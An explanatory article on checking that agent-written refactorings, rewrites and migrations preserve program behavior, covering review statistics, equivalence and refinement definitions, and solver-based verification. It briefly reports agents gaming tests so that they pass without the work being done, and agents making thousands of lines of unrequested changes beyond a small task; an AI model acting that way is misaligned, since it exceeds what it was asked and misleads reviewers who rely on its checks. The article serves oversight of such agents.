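# Verifying that autonomous coding agents preserve intended behavior across large changes

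## Coding agents, large code changes and how they are checked

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps with little human direction. Software teams use these agents to add features and fix bugs, and increasingly to restructure, rewrite or translate programs that people already depend on. A change to a program with users should preserve most of what the program does for them, and somebody has to verify that it does.

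Reading the new code used to be a large part of checking a change, but agents now write too much for that. The programmer Simon Willison describes an emulator of Amazon's cloud services that a swarm of agents wrote in 2026, with 29,684 commits (saved sets of changes) in the first three weeks, or about one a minute around the clock. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* reports that a team at the company built a product to which people never directly contributed any code.

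### A working session

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's agent Codex handles a user's request, written in ordinary language. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the request with standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the working folder, and sends all of it to the model as text. The model returns either a closing message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to open a file, change it or run the tests. The harness executes each tool call, appends the output to the text and queries the model again, until the model returns a closing message.

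One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex condenses the conversation when it passes a length threshold. By the end of a long restructuring, the model may therefore be working from a condensed record of the early steps. The agent may close with a single line saying that the requested file now exists. Its main output is the edited files, so those need to be checked.

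### From an edit to a merged change

Projects keep their code in a repository, which stores files and their history. A diff lists the line-by-line differences between two versions of those files. A commit saves a set of changes to the history in one step, with a short message describing them. GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, defines a pull request in *Pull requests* as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Merging makes the changes part of the project's main version. GitHub gathers each pull request's commits and diff, the author's description, the results of automated checks and the reviewers' comments in one place.

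A test is a small program that runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The expected result is the test's oracle, a general term for whatever decides whether an output is right. A project's tests together form its test suite. If a test passed before a change and fails after it, the likely cause is a regression, meaning behavior that used to work and no longer does.

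GitHub's *Continuous integration* defines continuous integration as frequently committing code to a shared repository to find errors early. A server can build the software and run the tests on every commit, and the results appear in the pull request. Once all the tests pass, the changes are "ready to be reviewed by a team member or merged". This wording allows changes to be merged without anyone having looked at them, and such changes have become common.

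### Four kinds of large change

How much of the software's behavior should stay the same depends on what the team set out to do. Checks compare the changed software with the reference program, which is the version before the change.

The simplest large changes move or rename code. For example, a developer might ask an agent to rename the function `getUsr` to `findUser` in the 300 files that mention it. This is refactoring, which *Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) defines as restructuring software "without changing its observable behavior". *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 51,412 refactoring operations in agents' commits to open-source Java projects. In commits whose messages announced a refactoring, the most frequent operation was renaming a variable. Renaming a variable inside one function is nearly harmless, but renaming something that a configuration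 file or another company's program refers to can break that file or program while everything inside the project still looks consistent.

Rewriting a component should change its internals but not how it interacts with the rest of the system. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026) describes such a rewrite in a nine-year-old open-source system for monitoring other software. A developer used agents to replace the core scripting engine, in a project that changed 77,000 lines in five weeks. Hundreds of organizations ran the system in production, and the dashboards, alerting rules and scripts that users had built on it had to keep working with the new engine.

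A migration moves a codebase to another language, framework or interface while keeping its function. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes a small one, in which an OpenAI engineer set Codex to rewrite Bazel Diff, a tool that decides which parts of a project need rebuilding, from Kotlin into Rust with a target of 100% compatibility. Large migrations now follow the same pattern. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists several, including the rewrite of the JavaScript runtime Bun and GitHub's move of the software behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. GitHub's team moved one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases along the way. A migration should keep outputs the same, but it should usually improve speed and memory use, which is often the reason for the move. The old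 program serves as a specification, a statement of what the new one must do, but it is hard to work from because much of its behavior is recorded only in the code. Engineer's Codex says this hidden behavior is what agents miss.

The hardest changes to check mix restructuring with new features or fixes. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to delete three lines of dead code and made 16,881 lines of structural changes in 89 files. In another project, an agent was asked to raise a timeout in an unreliable test, and the developers had to tell it to cut its changes to the minimum. These are extreme cases, but Tian and colleagues found unrequested refactoring in 21.43% of 3,691 agent-written patches for Java projects, compared with 36.72% of the human patches for the same issues. The agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates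 may have changed since. Patches with unrequested refactoring compiled less often, but the link between such refactoring and passing the tests was not statistically significant.

When a change mixes refactoring with a new feature, the restructured code should behave as before, while the feature should change what the program does. If the old and new versions behave differently when run side by side, the cause may be a regression or the change the team asked for. The commit message often doesn't help to tell which. Horikawa and colleagues found 36.6% of the refactoring operations in commits that they had not classed as explicitly aimed at refactoring.

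### What each check can notice

An agent's edit goes through a series of checks before it reaches users. Suppose a shop calculates its sale prices with a Python function that halves a price in cents and rounds the result, and an agent translates the function into TypeScript. Python's built-in `round` rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, so a 45-cent item sells for 22 cents. TypeScript's standard `Math.round` rounds an exact half up, so the same item sells for 23 cents.

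The compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. The type checker, often part of the compiler, checks that each value is the kind the surrounding code requires. Together they catch calls that still use a function's old name, so they work well for checking moves and renames. But both versions of the sale function take a number and return a number, so neither tool reports an error.

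Tests reveal differences only on the inputs someone thought to try. A test that halves a 40-cent price passes in both languages, and so does one at 47 cents, because 23.5 rounds to 24 under either rule. A price like 45 cents exposes the fault because the two rules round 22.5 differently. For old code with patchy tests, Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, recommends adding characterization tests before agents edit anything. These tests record what the program does now, whether or not anyone intended it. Using tests this way assumes that the agent does the work being tested, but an agent can also make tests pass without doing that work, which researchers call test gaming.

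Human reviewers know things that are not in the files. In an old system, Osmani writes, the repository no longer fully describes how the software behaves, because other teams' expectations and inherited services lie outside it. A reviewer may know, for example, that the accounting department reconciles sales to the cent. A reviewer can also ask whether anybody wanted the change, which no compiler can do. In an earlier essay, *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), Osmani argues that authors should supply evidence from automated tests and manual testing that a change works, so that reviewers can concentrate on risk, intent and accountability.

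In a staged release, the team gives the new version to a small share of users first, watches error rates, speed and complaints, and withdraws it if something goes wrong. This can expose failures on inputs that no tester imagined, but those failures affect real users. Monitoring also works best for crashes and slowdowns. If the new version added a cent to the price of some sale items, it would not trigger an alert, and the shop might run the faulty version for years.

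### Why reading every line stops being possible

According to Engineer's Codex, the Copilot migration took about three and a half months and roughly three weeks of its main engineer's time, and he had a team behind him. If he had spent three forty-hour weeks only reading the new code, he would have had to read more than 6,600 lines an hour. Reading is also a poor way to check such changes. The diff of a large rename consists of thousands of nearly identical lines, so one odd line is easy to miss. In a translation, a new file in another language replaces the old one, so the diff no longer shows corresponding lines side by side and the reviewer has to match them unaided.

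People have been reviewing code less thoroughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use had a formal review by a human other than the author. The rate was typically lower for those with AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The depth of review fell much further than its frequency. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on the rest. Some of the rest probably also contain AI code, since the analysis can count only AI use that leaves a trace.

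To ration human attention, Osmani proposes that a person, never the agent, divide an old codebase into zones. Agents would work freely where the code is isolated and well tested. Code of mixed quality would need characterization tests before agents change it. In areas such as billing, permissions and payroll, agents would work only if a human took part in every step. The research field of scalable oversight studies the larger problem of how limited overseers can supervise AI work that they could not fully check themselves.

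### A firm that ordered a doubling of output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of how AI tools affect code review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools.

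The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The researchers attribute a factor of about 1.5 to developers' own adoption and use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers cannot tell from their data how much of it AI caused. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

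| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comments. Late in the period the company also began routing some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

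He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. Their main evidence concerns reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, and the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company. In the one or two weeks after developers submitted AI-written changes, their bug fixes increased about as much as their new features. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and that the growing volume of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts.

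The revert rate is even weaker evidence that changes preserved behavior. People revert a change only after they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it, so nobody would have reverted the half-price sale. After a large migration, colleagues soon build on the new code. The migration then becomes so hard to undo that they patch its faults one at a time, and those patches don't count as reverts. The company's figures also come mostly from small changes, and many of the added pull requests were features and fixes, which are meant to alter behavior. A low revert rate under these conditions means that few changes went wrong visibly and early enough for a colleague to revert them.

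Anyone who accepts a large change without reading it therefore needs answers to three questions. Which behavior must stay the same, given that some of the old behavior is accidental and some of the changes are intended? What evidence shows that it has stayed the same? Is that evidence still valid if the agent that made the change was trying to defeat the check?

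## What it means for a program's behavior to stay the same

Whether a change preserves a program's behavior depends on which inputs people give it and what they observe. In the half-price sale, the Python and TypeScript versions of the function return different results for a 45-cent item. If every price in the shop were an even number of cents, their results would always match, and there would be no reason to object to the translation.

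### Observational equivalence

Two programs are observationally equivalent if no permitted input makes their observable behavior differ. Anyone who applies this definition has to make three choices:

- the permitted inputs, a set D, where an input includes both the arguments a caller supplies and any stored data the program starts from
- the observables, O, which are the parts of the behavior to compare, such as results and errors
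- assumptions about the environment, meaning how clocks, files, networks and other software behave during the run

Programs P and Q are equivalent relative to these choices if O(P(x)) = O(Q(x)) for every x in D whenever the assumptions hold. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this form for its AI-based program comparison tool, FEAGENT, and adds a rule for time limits. The paper requires users to make these choices before the comparison. Otherwise, an assessor could remove any disagreement by declaring the input that caused it out of scope.

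*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) gives a more traditional definition, in which two programs are equivalent if no larger program can distinguish between them. Only differences that the calling code can observe count, so names and intermediate steps hidden from it don't matter. The paper itself uses a stricter definition that also compares the final values of chosen variables, and would therefore reject some refactorings that no caller could notice.

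### The midpoint of two integers

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. Each step computes the midpoint of two positions, `lo` and `hi`. Programmers long wrote this as `(lo + hi) / 2`, the sum form. An alternative is the difference form, `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`, which is equal to the sum form in ordinary algebra.

In Java, a 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and larger sums wrap around to negative numbers. If `lo` is 2,000,000,000 and `hi` is 2,100,000,000, their sum, 4,100,000,000, wraps to -194,967,296, so `(lo + hi) / 2` gives -97,483,648. The expression `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` gives the true midpoint, 2,050,000,000. Java also drops the fraction when it divides integers, so the two expressions can also disagree if `lo` is larger than `hi` or if the inputs can be negative.

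| Permitted inputs | Equivalent? | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Both from 0 to 2^30 − 1, `lo` no larger than `hi` | Yes | None |
| Both from 0 to 2^31 − 1, `lo` no larger than `hi` | No | 2,000,000,000 and 2,100,000,000 |
| Both from 0 to 2^30 − 1, in any order | No | `lo` = 3, `hi` = 0 gives 1 and 2 |
| Negative numbers allowed, `lo` no larger than `hi` | No | `lo` = −3, `hi` = 0 gives −1 and −2 |

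The "yes" in the table has a short proof. If neither input exceeds 2^30 − 1, their sum is at most 2^31 − 2, so nothing wraps. Let d = hi − lo, which is zero or more. The sum is then 2·lo + d, and halving it and dropping any fraction gives lo + ⌊d/2⌋, which is what the difference form computes.

*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a real fault caused by the sum form. Bloch had used it in the binary search of Java's standard library, where the fault went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke a program. Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* contained the same fault for two decades, in a search that Bentley had proved correct and tested. The proof treated the midpoint as a true average, which holds only when the sum fits in the integer type. The fault can appear only in arrays of about a billion elements or more, which were inconceivable when Bentley wrote. Yet the two forms disagree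 on about half of all pairs with 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi`. Testing the midpoint calculation on random pairs from that whole range would have exposed the fault within a few tries, but testing the search on lists of ordinary size would never have exposed it.

### Which behavior counts

Suppose the shop has a program that exports 1,000 items and their prices to a file. The old version requests one price at a time from a price service and writes each row as the price arrives. An agent rewrites the program to request all the prices together, check them in memory, and then write the file. If item 500 has an invalid price, both versions stop with an error.

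| What the team compares | Old version | New version | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return value after a successful run | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| File after a successful run | 1,000 rows | The same 1,000 rows | Yes |
| Error when item 500 is invalid | "Invalid price" | "Invalid price" | Yes |
| File after that error | 499 rows | No file | No |
| Network calls | 1,000 | 1 | No |
| Running time | Waits for 1,000 replies | Waits for one reply | No |
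| Memory | Holds one row | Holds every row | No |

A team that compares only return values, errors and successful exports will judge the rewrite equivalent. Whether the other differences matter depends on the tools that use the program's output and the amount of data it handles. If another tool picks up incomplete files and resumes from the last row, the rewrite breaks that tool. If the shop has ten million items, the new version could run out of memory and crash where the old one finished.

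Even the match between the files depends on the environment, because it assumes that no price changes during the export. If prices change, the old version can mix earlier and later prices in one file. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) handles this kind of variation by treating the values returned by shared outside functions as part of the input, so that both versions receive the same values. Programs whose parts run at the same time are harder to compare, because the order in which the parts' steps run can change the output. Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman (2012) point out that under the standard definition of equivalence, such a program isn't even equivalent to itself. One remedy is to compare the sets of outputs that each version could produce.

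Whether a program's behavior counts as unchanged also depends on how its outputs are compared. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) asked 11 language models to convert short Python 2 functions to Python 3. On 20 functions chosen because conversion could silently alter them, 39.7% of 660 attempts counted as changing the behavior when both value and type had to match, but only about 26.7% did under Python's ordinary equality test. For example, dividing 4 by 2 gives the integer 2 in Python 2 and the decimal number 2.0 in Python 3. Ordinary equality treats these as the same, but a caller that uses the result as a list index gets an error from 2.0. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may make fewer such mistakes, but a loose comparison would still miss those that remain.

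Timing matters most in security. Some programs compare secrets in constant time, meaning that the comparison takes equally long whether a guess is nearly right or entirely wrong, so an attacker learns nothing by timing it. An agent that simplified this code to an ordinary comparison would preserve every return value but remove the protection. Compilers already make mistakes of this kind. *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) shows that several standard optimizations violate security guarantees in the source code, although researchers had formally proved those optimizations correct. The proofs covered what the program computes, but not these guarantees. *Fun with flags How Compilers Break and Fix Constant Time Code* (2026) examines how two widely used compilers, GCC and LLVM, still reintroduce timing leaks.

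### Partial equivalence, refinement and specifications

Researchers often prove something weaker than full equivalence. According to *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022), the most common choice is partial equivalence, which means that if both programs terminate on the same input, they return the same output. A rewrite that ran forever on every input would be partially equivalent to any reference program, because there would be no input on which both finished.

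Partial equivalence is also not transitive, so, as *Operationally-based Program Equivalence Proofs using LCTRSs* (2020) notes, it is not a true equivalence relation. For example, a program that never finishes is partially equivalent both to a program that returns 1 and to a program that returns 2, but those two are not partially equivalent to each other. An agent could therefore restructure a program in many small steps, pass a partial equivalence check at each one and still end with different behavior if some intermediate version never finished. A separate proof that every version terminates rules this out.

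A new program refines an old one if, on every permitted input, it does only what the old one was allowed to do. If the old program could return any of several results, the new one may always return the same one, but it may not return a result outside that set. Hanging must also count as a behavior, because otherwise a program that never produced anything would refine every other program. Refinement is one-sided, and two programs are equivalent when each refines the other.

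The midpoint example shows why the direction of refinement matters. Java defines what happens when a sum is too large, so with 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi` neither form refines the other. C leaves the result undefined, which allows the program to do anything. In C, the difference form therefore refines the sum form, because it gives the same answer when the sum fits and a sensible one when it overflows. Replacing the difference form with the sum form would be an error. Compilers constantly rely on this asymmetry. *Alive2 Part 1*, an introduction to a tool that checks compiler optimizations, explains that a compiler may turn an undefined overflow into one that wraps around, but may not do the reverse.

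A specification defines the allowed results without referring to an older program. Two programs can satisfy the same specification and still differ. For instance, if it allows a list of customers in any order, the programs can return different orders. If the old program satisfies a specification and the new one refines the old, the new one satisfies it too, even if nobody wrote the specification down. Strichman and Godlin argue in *Regression Verification* that describing what code should do is often at least as complicated as writing it. Comparing the new version with the old one avoids that work, but any fault in the old version becomes part of the standard.

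### Actual and intended behavior

An agent that translated Bloch's binary search and preserved its behavior exactly would also preserve its failure on huge arrays. That translation would pass a check for full equivalence, and a corrected version would fail. The old program is reliable evidence of what users get but weaker evidence of what its programmers intended.

*Conditional equivalence* (Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo, 2010) proposed a relation for changes meant to alter some behavior, in which the two versions need to agree only on a subset of the inputs. For the midpoint, that subset could be the pairs with 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi` whose sum fits in 32 bits. Charalambous and colleagues define the subset through a property that marks the behavior worth keeping. The new version must agree with the old one wherever the old one had the property, and may differ elsewhere.

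The conditional check leaves so much freedom that a midpoint function returning 7 for every oversized sum would pass. Verifying a bug fix therefore requires showing both that behavior is unchanged where the old version was right and that the new behavior is correct where the old version was wrong. Comparison with the old program can establish only the first claim, so the second needs a specification or a person who knows the right answer.

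Charalambous and colleagues also give an example of a change that should alter one output and leave another alone. A function trims a box by a fixed margin. The old version mistakenly reduces only the width, by 2, and the new version reduces the height as well. A caller named `usable_width` reads only the width. Comparing the whole box would report the repair as a difference, while comparing only the width would ignore the repair and still expose an accidental change to the value the caller uses. Such accidents are common. Charalambous and colleagues cite a finding that between 14.8% and 24.4% of fixes made after release in major operating systems were incorrect.

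The narrower comparison is safe only if nothing else reads the height. A tool can search for every caller inside one repository, but a public library has callers its developers will never see.

Kachroo and colleagues distinguish a candidate regression, where the new program loses or changes required behavior, from a candidate extension, where it does something the reference program did not. They add that equivalence alone can't show whether an extension is wanted. For a large agent-written change, it helps to separate preserving behavior from fixing bugs. The agent can first translate the program with its known bugs intact, so the team can compare all of the old and new behavior, and then fix each bug in its own small change. The drawback is having to copy known faults into the new code on purpose.

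### Users who depend on undocumented behavior

Users sometimes rely on a bug or accidental behavior in the old version, so it can't simply be removed. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a system has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors, regardless of what its developers promise in the documentation. Osmani, quoted by Willison, warns that some user is already "caching your bugs".

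*Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021) gives an engineer's account of how programmers came to depend on the order of items in Java's hash tables. A hash table stores items so that a program can find them quickly, and it returns them in no particular order. According to Java's documentation, the order is not guaranteed and may change. In practice it stayed the same for years at a time, so programmers wrote tests that passed only if the items came back in that order. A new major version of Java could then break code in thousands of places. The new version was a legitimate refinement under the written specification, which allowed any order, but it was a regression for the people whose tests failed.

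The maintainers of JUnit, a Java testing tool, ran into this problem when Java 7 changed the order in which their users' tests ran. They responded by officially guaranteeing the old order. The writer's own colleagues instead changed their copy of Java to shuffle the order between runs so that nobody could depend on it, though they first had to get the existing faulty tests repaired. A written warning had not prevented this dependence, and the same thing happened at Google. According to Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93*, the company introduced a hash function with a comment stating that its algorithm might change, but some production systems still used its outputs as lasting labels for stored data, which delayed improvements to the function.

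An agent may correctly conclude from a warning in the documentation that a change is allowed, but it can't tell from the repository whether a customer's script depends on the old behavior anyway. The risk depends on the number and kind of users. It is low for a function with three callers in the same project, because the agent can inspect all three. For a widely used interface, Hyrum's law taken literally would rule out every change, including the speedup that motivated the migration. Choosing which observable behavior to preserve in such a system therefore means deciding which users to protect and which to warn.

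### Why no algorithm can decide every case

Once a team has fixed the inputs, observables and assumptions, any two programs are either equivalent or not. But no algorithm can correctly decide which for every pair. The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish on a given input.

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm solves the halting problem. If one did, somebody could write a program that reads any program's text, uses the algorithm to check whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, this program would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction.

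An algorithm for equivalence would solve the halting problem too. Take any program P and any input i, and consider two functions:

```
def wrapped(x):
    run(P, i)      # discard whatever P returns
    return 0

def zero(x):
    return 0
```

If P halts on i, `wrapped` returns 0 for every x, just as `zero` does. If P runs forever on i, `wrapped` never returns. The two functions are equivalent exactly when P halts on i, so anyone who could always decide equivalence could always decide halting.

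Checking only for partial equivalence leads to the same contradiction if `wrapped` returns 1 instead of 0. The two functions are then partially equivalent exactly when P never halts on i. The change is needed because the functions as written agree whenever both finish, so they are always partially equivalent.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. *Recursive Functions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of whether a program correctly performs addition. Computing the same function as one reference program is also such a property, so the result applies even to a team that only compares new code with a single old system.

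Rice's theorem rules out a single method that always gives a correct answer for every program. It still allows proofs about particular pairs, and Rice wrote that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". For example, the short argument about midpoints below 2^30 is a complete proof of equivalence for one pair. A practical checker can accept only certain kinds of program, or report that the result is unknown.

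For the midpoint functions, trying every input would also work in principle, because both functions always finish and there are only 2^64 pairs of 32-bit integers. At a billion pairs a second, this would take about 585 years. The algebra takes a few lines, and automated solvers can find arguments of that kind. Showing that two programs agree is harder than showing that they differ, because it requires an argument that covers every permitted input rather than a single counterexample.

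Comparing successive versions of a program is often easier than proving one correct from scratch. *Regression verification*, by Godlin and Strichman, gives three reasons. First, nobody has to specify what the program should do. Second, the task splits naturally into smaller ones, such as comparing each old function with its new counterpart. Third, loops are usually the hardest part of a proof, but here the proof can start from the assumption that the old and new loops have agreed so far. A change that only renames things keeps all three advantages, while a rewrite in another language that also reorganizes the functions and loops may keep only the first.

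## Proving that two versions of a program are equivalent

A few lines of algebra proved that the two midpoint formulas agree when neither input exceeds 2^30 − 1. Writing such a proof by hand for every function in a large change would take far too long. Tools can automate many of these proofs by searching for an input on which the two versions differ and showing that none exists.

### Searching for a difference with a solver

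An SMT solver takes a logical formula with unknowns and looks for values that make it true. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are rules for things such as 32-bit arithmetic. To compare two functions, a tool builds a formula that is true exactly when both functions receive the same permitted input and return different results. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the functions are equivalent on every permitted input.

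In SMT-LIB, the solvers' common input language, the comparison of the midpoint functions looks like this:

```
(declare-const lo (_ BitVec 32))
(declare-const hi (_ BitVec 32))
(assert (bvsle #x00000000 lo))
(assert (bvsle lo hi))
(assert (bvsle hi #x3fffffff))
(assert (not (= (bvsdiv (bvadd lo hi) #x00000002)
                (bvadd lo (bvsdiv (bvsub hi lo) #x00000002)))))
(check-sat)
```

The first two lines declare two unknown 32-bit numbers. The next three limit them to 0 ≤ `lo` ≤ `hi` ≤ 2^30 − 1, which is `3fffffff` in hexadecimal. The last assertion requires the sum form and the difference form to give different results. The operations `bvadd` and `bvsdiv` add and divide 32-bit integers as Java does. The result is `unsat`, which means no values satisfy all the assertions, so the two forms are equivalent on this range.

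Without the line that limits `hi`, the solver returns `sat` and can print a counterexample, such as `lo` = 1 and `hi` = 2,147,483,647. For these values, the sum form gives −1,073,741,824 and the difference form gives 1,073,741,824.

The solver typically rewrites each 32-bit operation as a circuit of true-or-false steps on single bits. When a partial choice of bits leads to a contradiction, the solver records the cause and skips every other choice that would fail for the same reason, so it doesn't have to try the pairs one at a time. The search can still take too long, so tools set a time limit and sometimes return no verdict.

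Most functions also contain branches and change stored data. Symbolic execution handles this by running a program with unknowns in place of its inputs. For each path through the code, it records the condition for taking that path and the results. Suppose the shop halves only prices of 100 cents or more. The function then has two paths, one that returns p when p < 100 and one that returns p/2 when p ≥ 100. Joining the paths with "or" gives one formula for the whole function. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Its formulas cover the return value, the final contents of every stored table and the sequence of messages the program emits.

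### Loops and recursion

A loop may run any number of times, so a tool can't always list every path through it. Bounded unrolling replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and ignores longer runs. If the solver finds no difference between the two versions, the result holds only for runs within the bound.

Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, describe a fault that no practical limit on loop unrolling would expose. A C function stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer, so a string of 2^32 + 3 characters gets the length 3, and the function copies three characters. A language model's Rust translation also computes the length as 3, but then loops over the entire string and crashes. An earlier tool, VERT, which unrolled each loop at most 14 times in this comparison, did not find the fault.

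To cover any number of loop iterations, a proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every iteration. When comparing two programs, the invariant can describe how their variables correspond. Kim and colleagues give the example of a function that sorts a copy of a list and checks whether any two neighboring items are equal. The C version uses an index i, while the Rust version slides a two-item window along the list. The invariant is that both copies hold the same sorted list and the window starts at position i − 1. The proof shows that the invariant is true when the loops begin, and that after each iteration either both loops stop with the same answer or both continue and the invariant is still true. It can show this without stating what the function is for.

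A product program combines the two versions into one, so that a verifier for single programs can compare them. The simplest kind runs one version after the other on the same input and asserts that the outputs match. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* points out that this makes no use of the similarity between the versions. If each version has a loop, the verifier has to work out everything the first loop computes before it reaches the second. A better product program alternates between the loops, one iteration of each at a time. Corresponding variables then stay equal throughout, and the invariant can simply state that they are equal.

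Godlin and Strichman developed a rule for recursive functions, which call themselves. It also covers loops, because their tool first turns every loop into a recursive function. Consider two ways of adding the numbers from 1 to n:

```
int old_sum(int n) { if (n <= 0) return 0; return n + old_sum(n - 1); }
int new_sum(int n) { if (n < 1)  return 0; return new_sum(n - 1) + n; }
```

The tool replaces both inner calls with U(n − 1), where U is an unknown function. The solver may assume only that U returns equal outputs for equal inputs. It compares n + U(n − 1) with U(n − 1) + n, which are equal whatever U returns. Since no loops or recursion remain, the solver can always reach an answer.

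The argument is a proof by induction, so it is not circular to assume that the inner calls agree when showing that the outer ones do. The innermost calls make no further calls, so the check covers them completely, and each outer call then agrees because the calls inside it do. A run that never ends has no innermost call, so the rule proves only partial equivalence.

The tool starts with functions that call nothing else and works upward. Once it has proved a pair equivalent, it replaces calls to either function with calls to the same unknown function, so it never has to analyze more than one pair of function bodies at a time. This causes some false alarms. For example, if a function always returns a positive number and an agent removes a needless absolute-value operation around a call to it, the tool would report a difference that can't occur, because the unknown function could return −1.

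The rule usually fails when the two versions call themselves on different inputs. For example, one version of a Fibonacci function might call itself on n − 1 and n − 2, and another on n − 2 and n − 3. Expanding the first version's call on n − 1 makes the two match, and *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* automates the search for such expansions. Expansion doesn't help if one function adds up a list from the front and the other from the back, even though the totals are the same and a person reviewing an agent's rewrite would accept the change at a glance.

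### Translation validation

Proving that a compiler always produces correct code is a very large task. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each run of the compiler instead. After each run, a separate tool compares the compiled code with the source program. The compiler can then contain faults, as long as the tool catches them when they affect the output.

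*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to LLVM, a framework used by compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift. These compilers translate programs into a shared intermediate language. Alive2 compares a function in that language before and after an optimization and tests whether the new version refines the old. It unrolls loops only up to a bound, so it can miss faults, but its developers designed it to avoid false alarms. They ran it on LLVM's test suite and found 47 new bugs, 28 of which LLVM's developers had fixed by publication.

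Translation validation gets harder as the translator changes the program more. The lecture slides *Formal Verification of Compilers* describe a 2013 project on seL4, an operating-system kernel with 9,500 lines of C. The validator confirmed almost all of the compiled code in one hour at a low optimization level. At the next level, it took four and a half hours and confirmed about 55%.

The method seems well suited to coding agents. Nobody can prove that a language model always translates correctly, but the check doesn't depend on how the new code was produced. Dasu and colleagues therefore design their system to treat the model that writes the translation as untrusted.

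Pnueli and colleagues, however, require a common semantic framework, one precise account of what both the source and the target code do. Compilers meet this condition, but agents often don't. Even LLVM's developers had trouble supplying such an account. Lopes and colleagues found at least five possible meanings for how one common instruction treats a certain kind of undefined value. Different parts of the compiler relied on several of these meanings, which caused wrong machine code in released software. The developers had to agree on one meaning before anyone could say which optimizations were faulty.

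Treating an agent as an untrusted compiler works for refactorings and migrations, where the old code is a precise source. For example, an OpenAI engineer asked Codex to translate Bazel Diff from Kotlin to Rust. However, agents often start from a request in ordinary language, such as one for a faster checkout page with friendlier error messages. The old code determines what the prices should be, but there is nothing to compare the new messages with. In a mixed change like this, the approach works only for the parts that somebody has marked as fixed.

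Agents also depart further from the source code than compilers do. Kim and colleagues note that compiler validators often use known transformation patterns, while a language model may restructure the code arbitrarily to make it idiomatic Rust.

### Methods that work on large codebases

Certain kernel functions in Red Hat's commercial version of Linux should behave the same throughout a major release. Malík and Vojnar's *Automatically Checking Semantic Equivalence between Versions of Large-Scale C Projects* presents DiffKemp, a tool that checks this. It relies mostly on matching and avoids heavier formal methods.

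DiffKemp translates both versions of a program into LLVM's intermediate language and simplifies them, for example by deleting code that can never run. It then steps through the two versions of a function together, pairing up their variables and checking that each instruction performs the same operation on paired values. Where the code differs, DiffKemp checks whether the difference matches one of a list of harmless patterns, such as inverting a condition and swapping its branches, or moving a block of code past other code that doesn't depend on it. If no pattern matches, it reports a difference.

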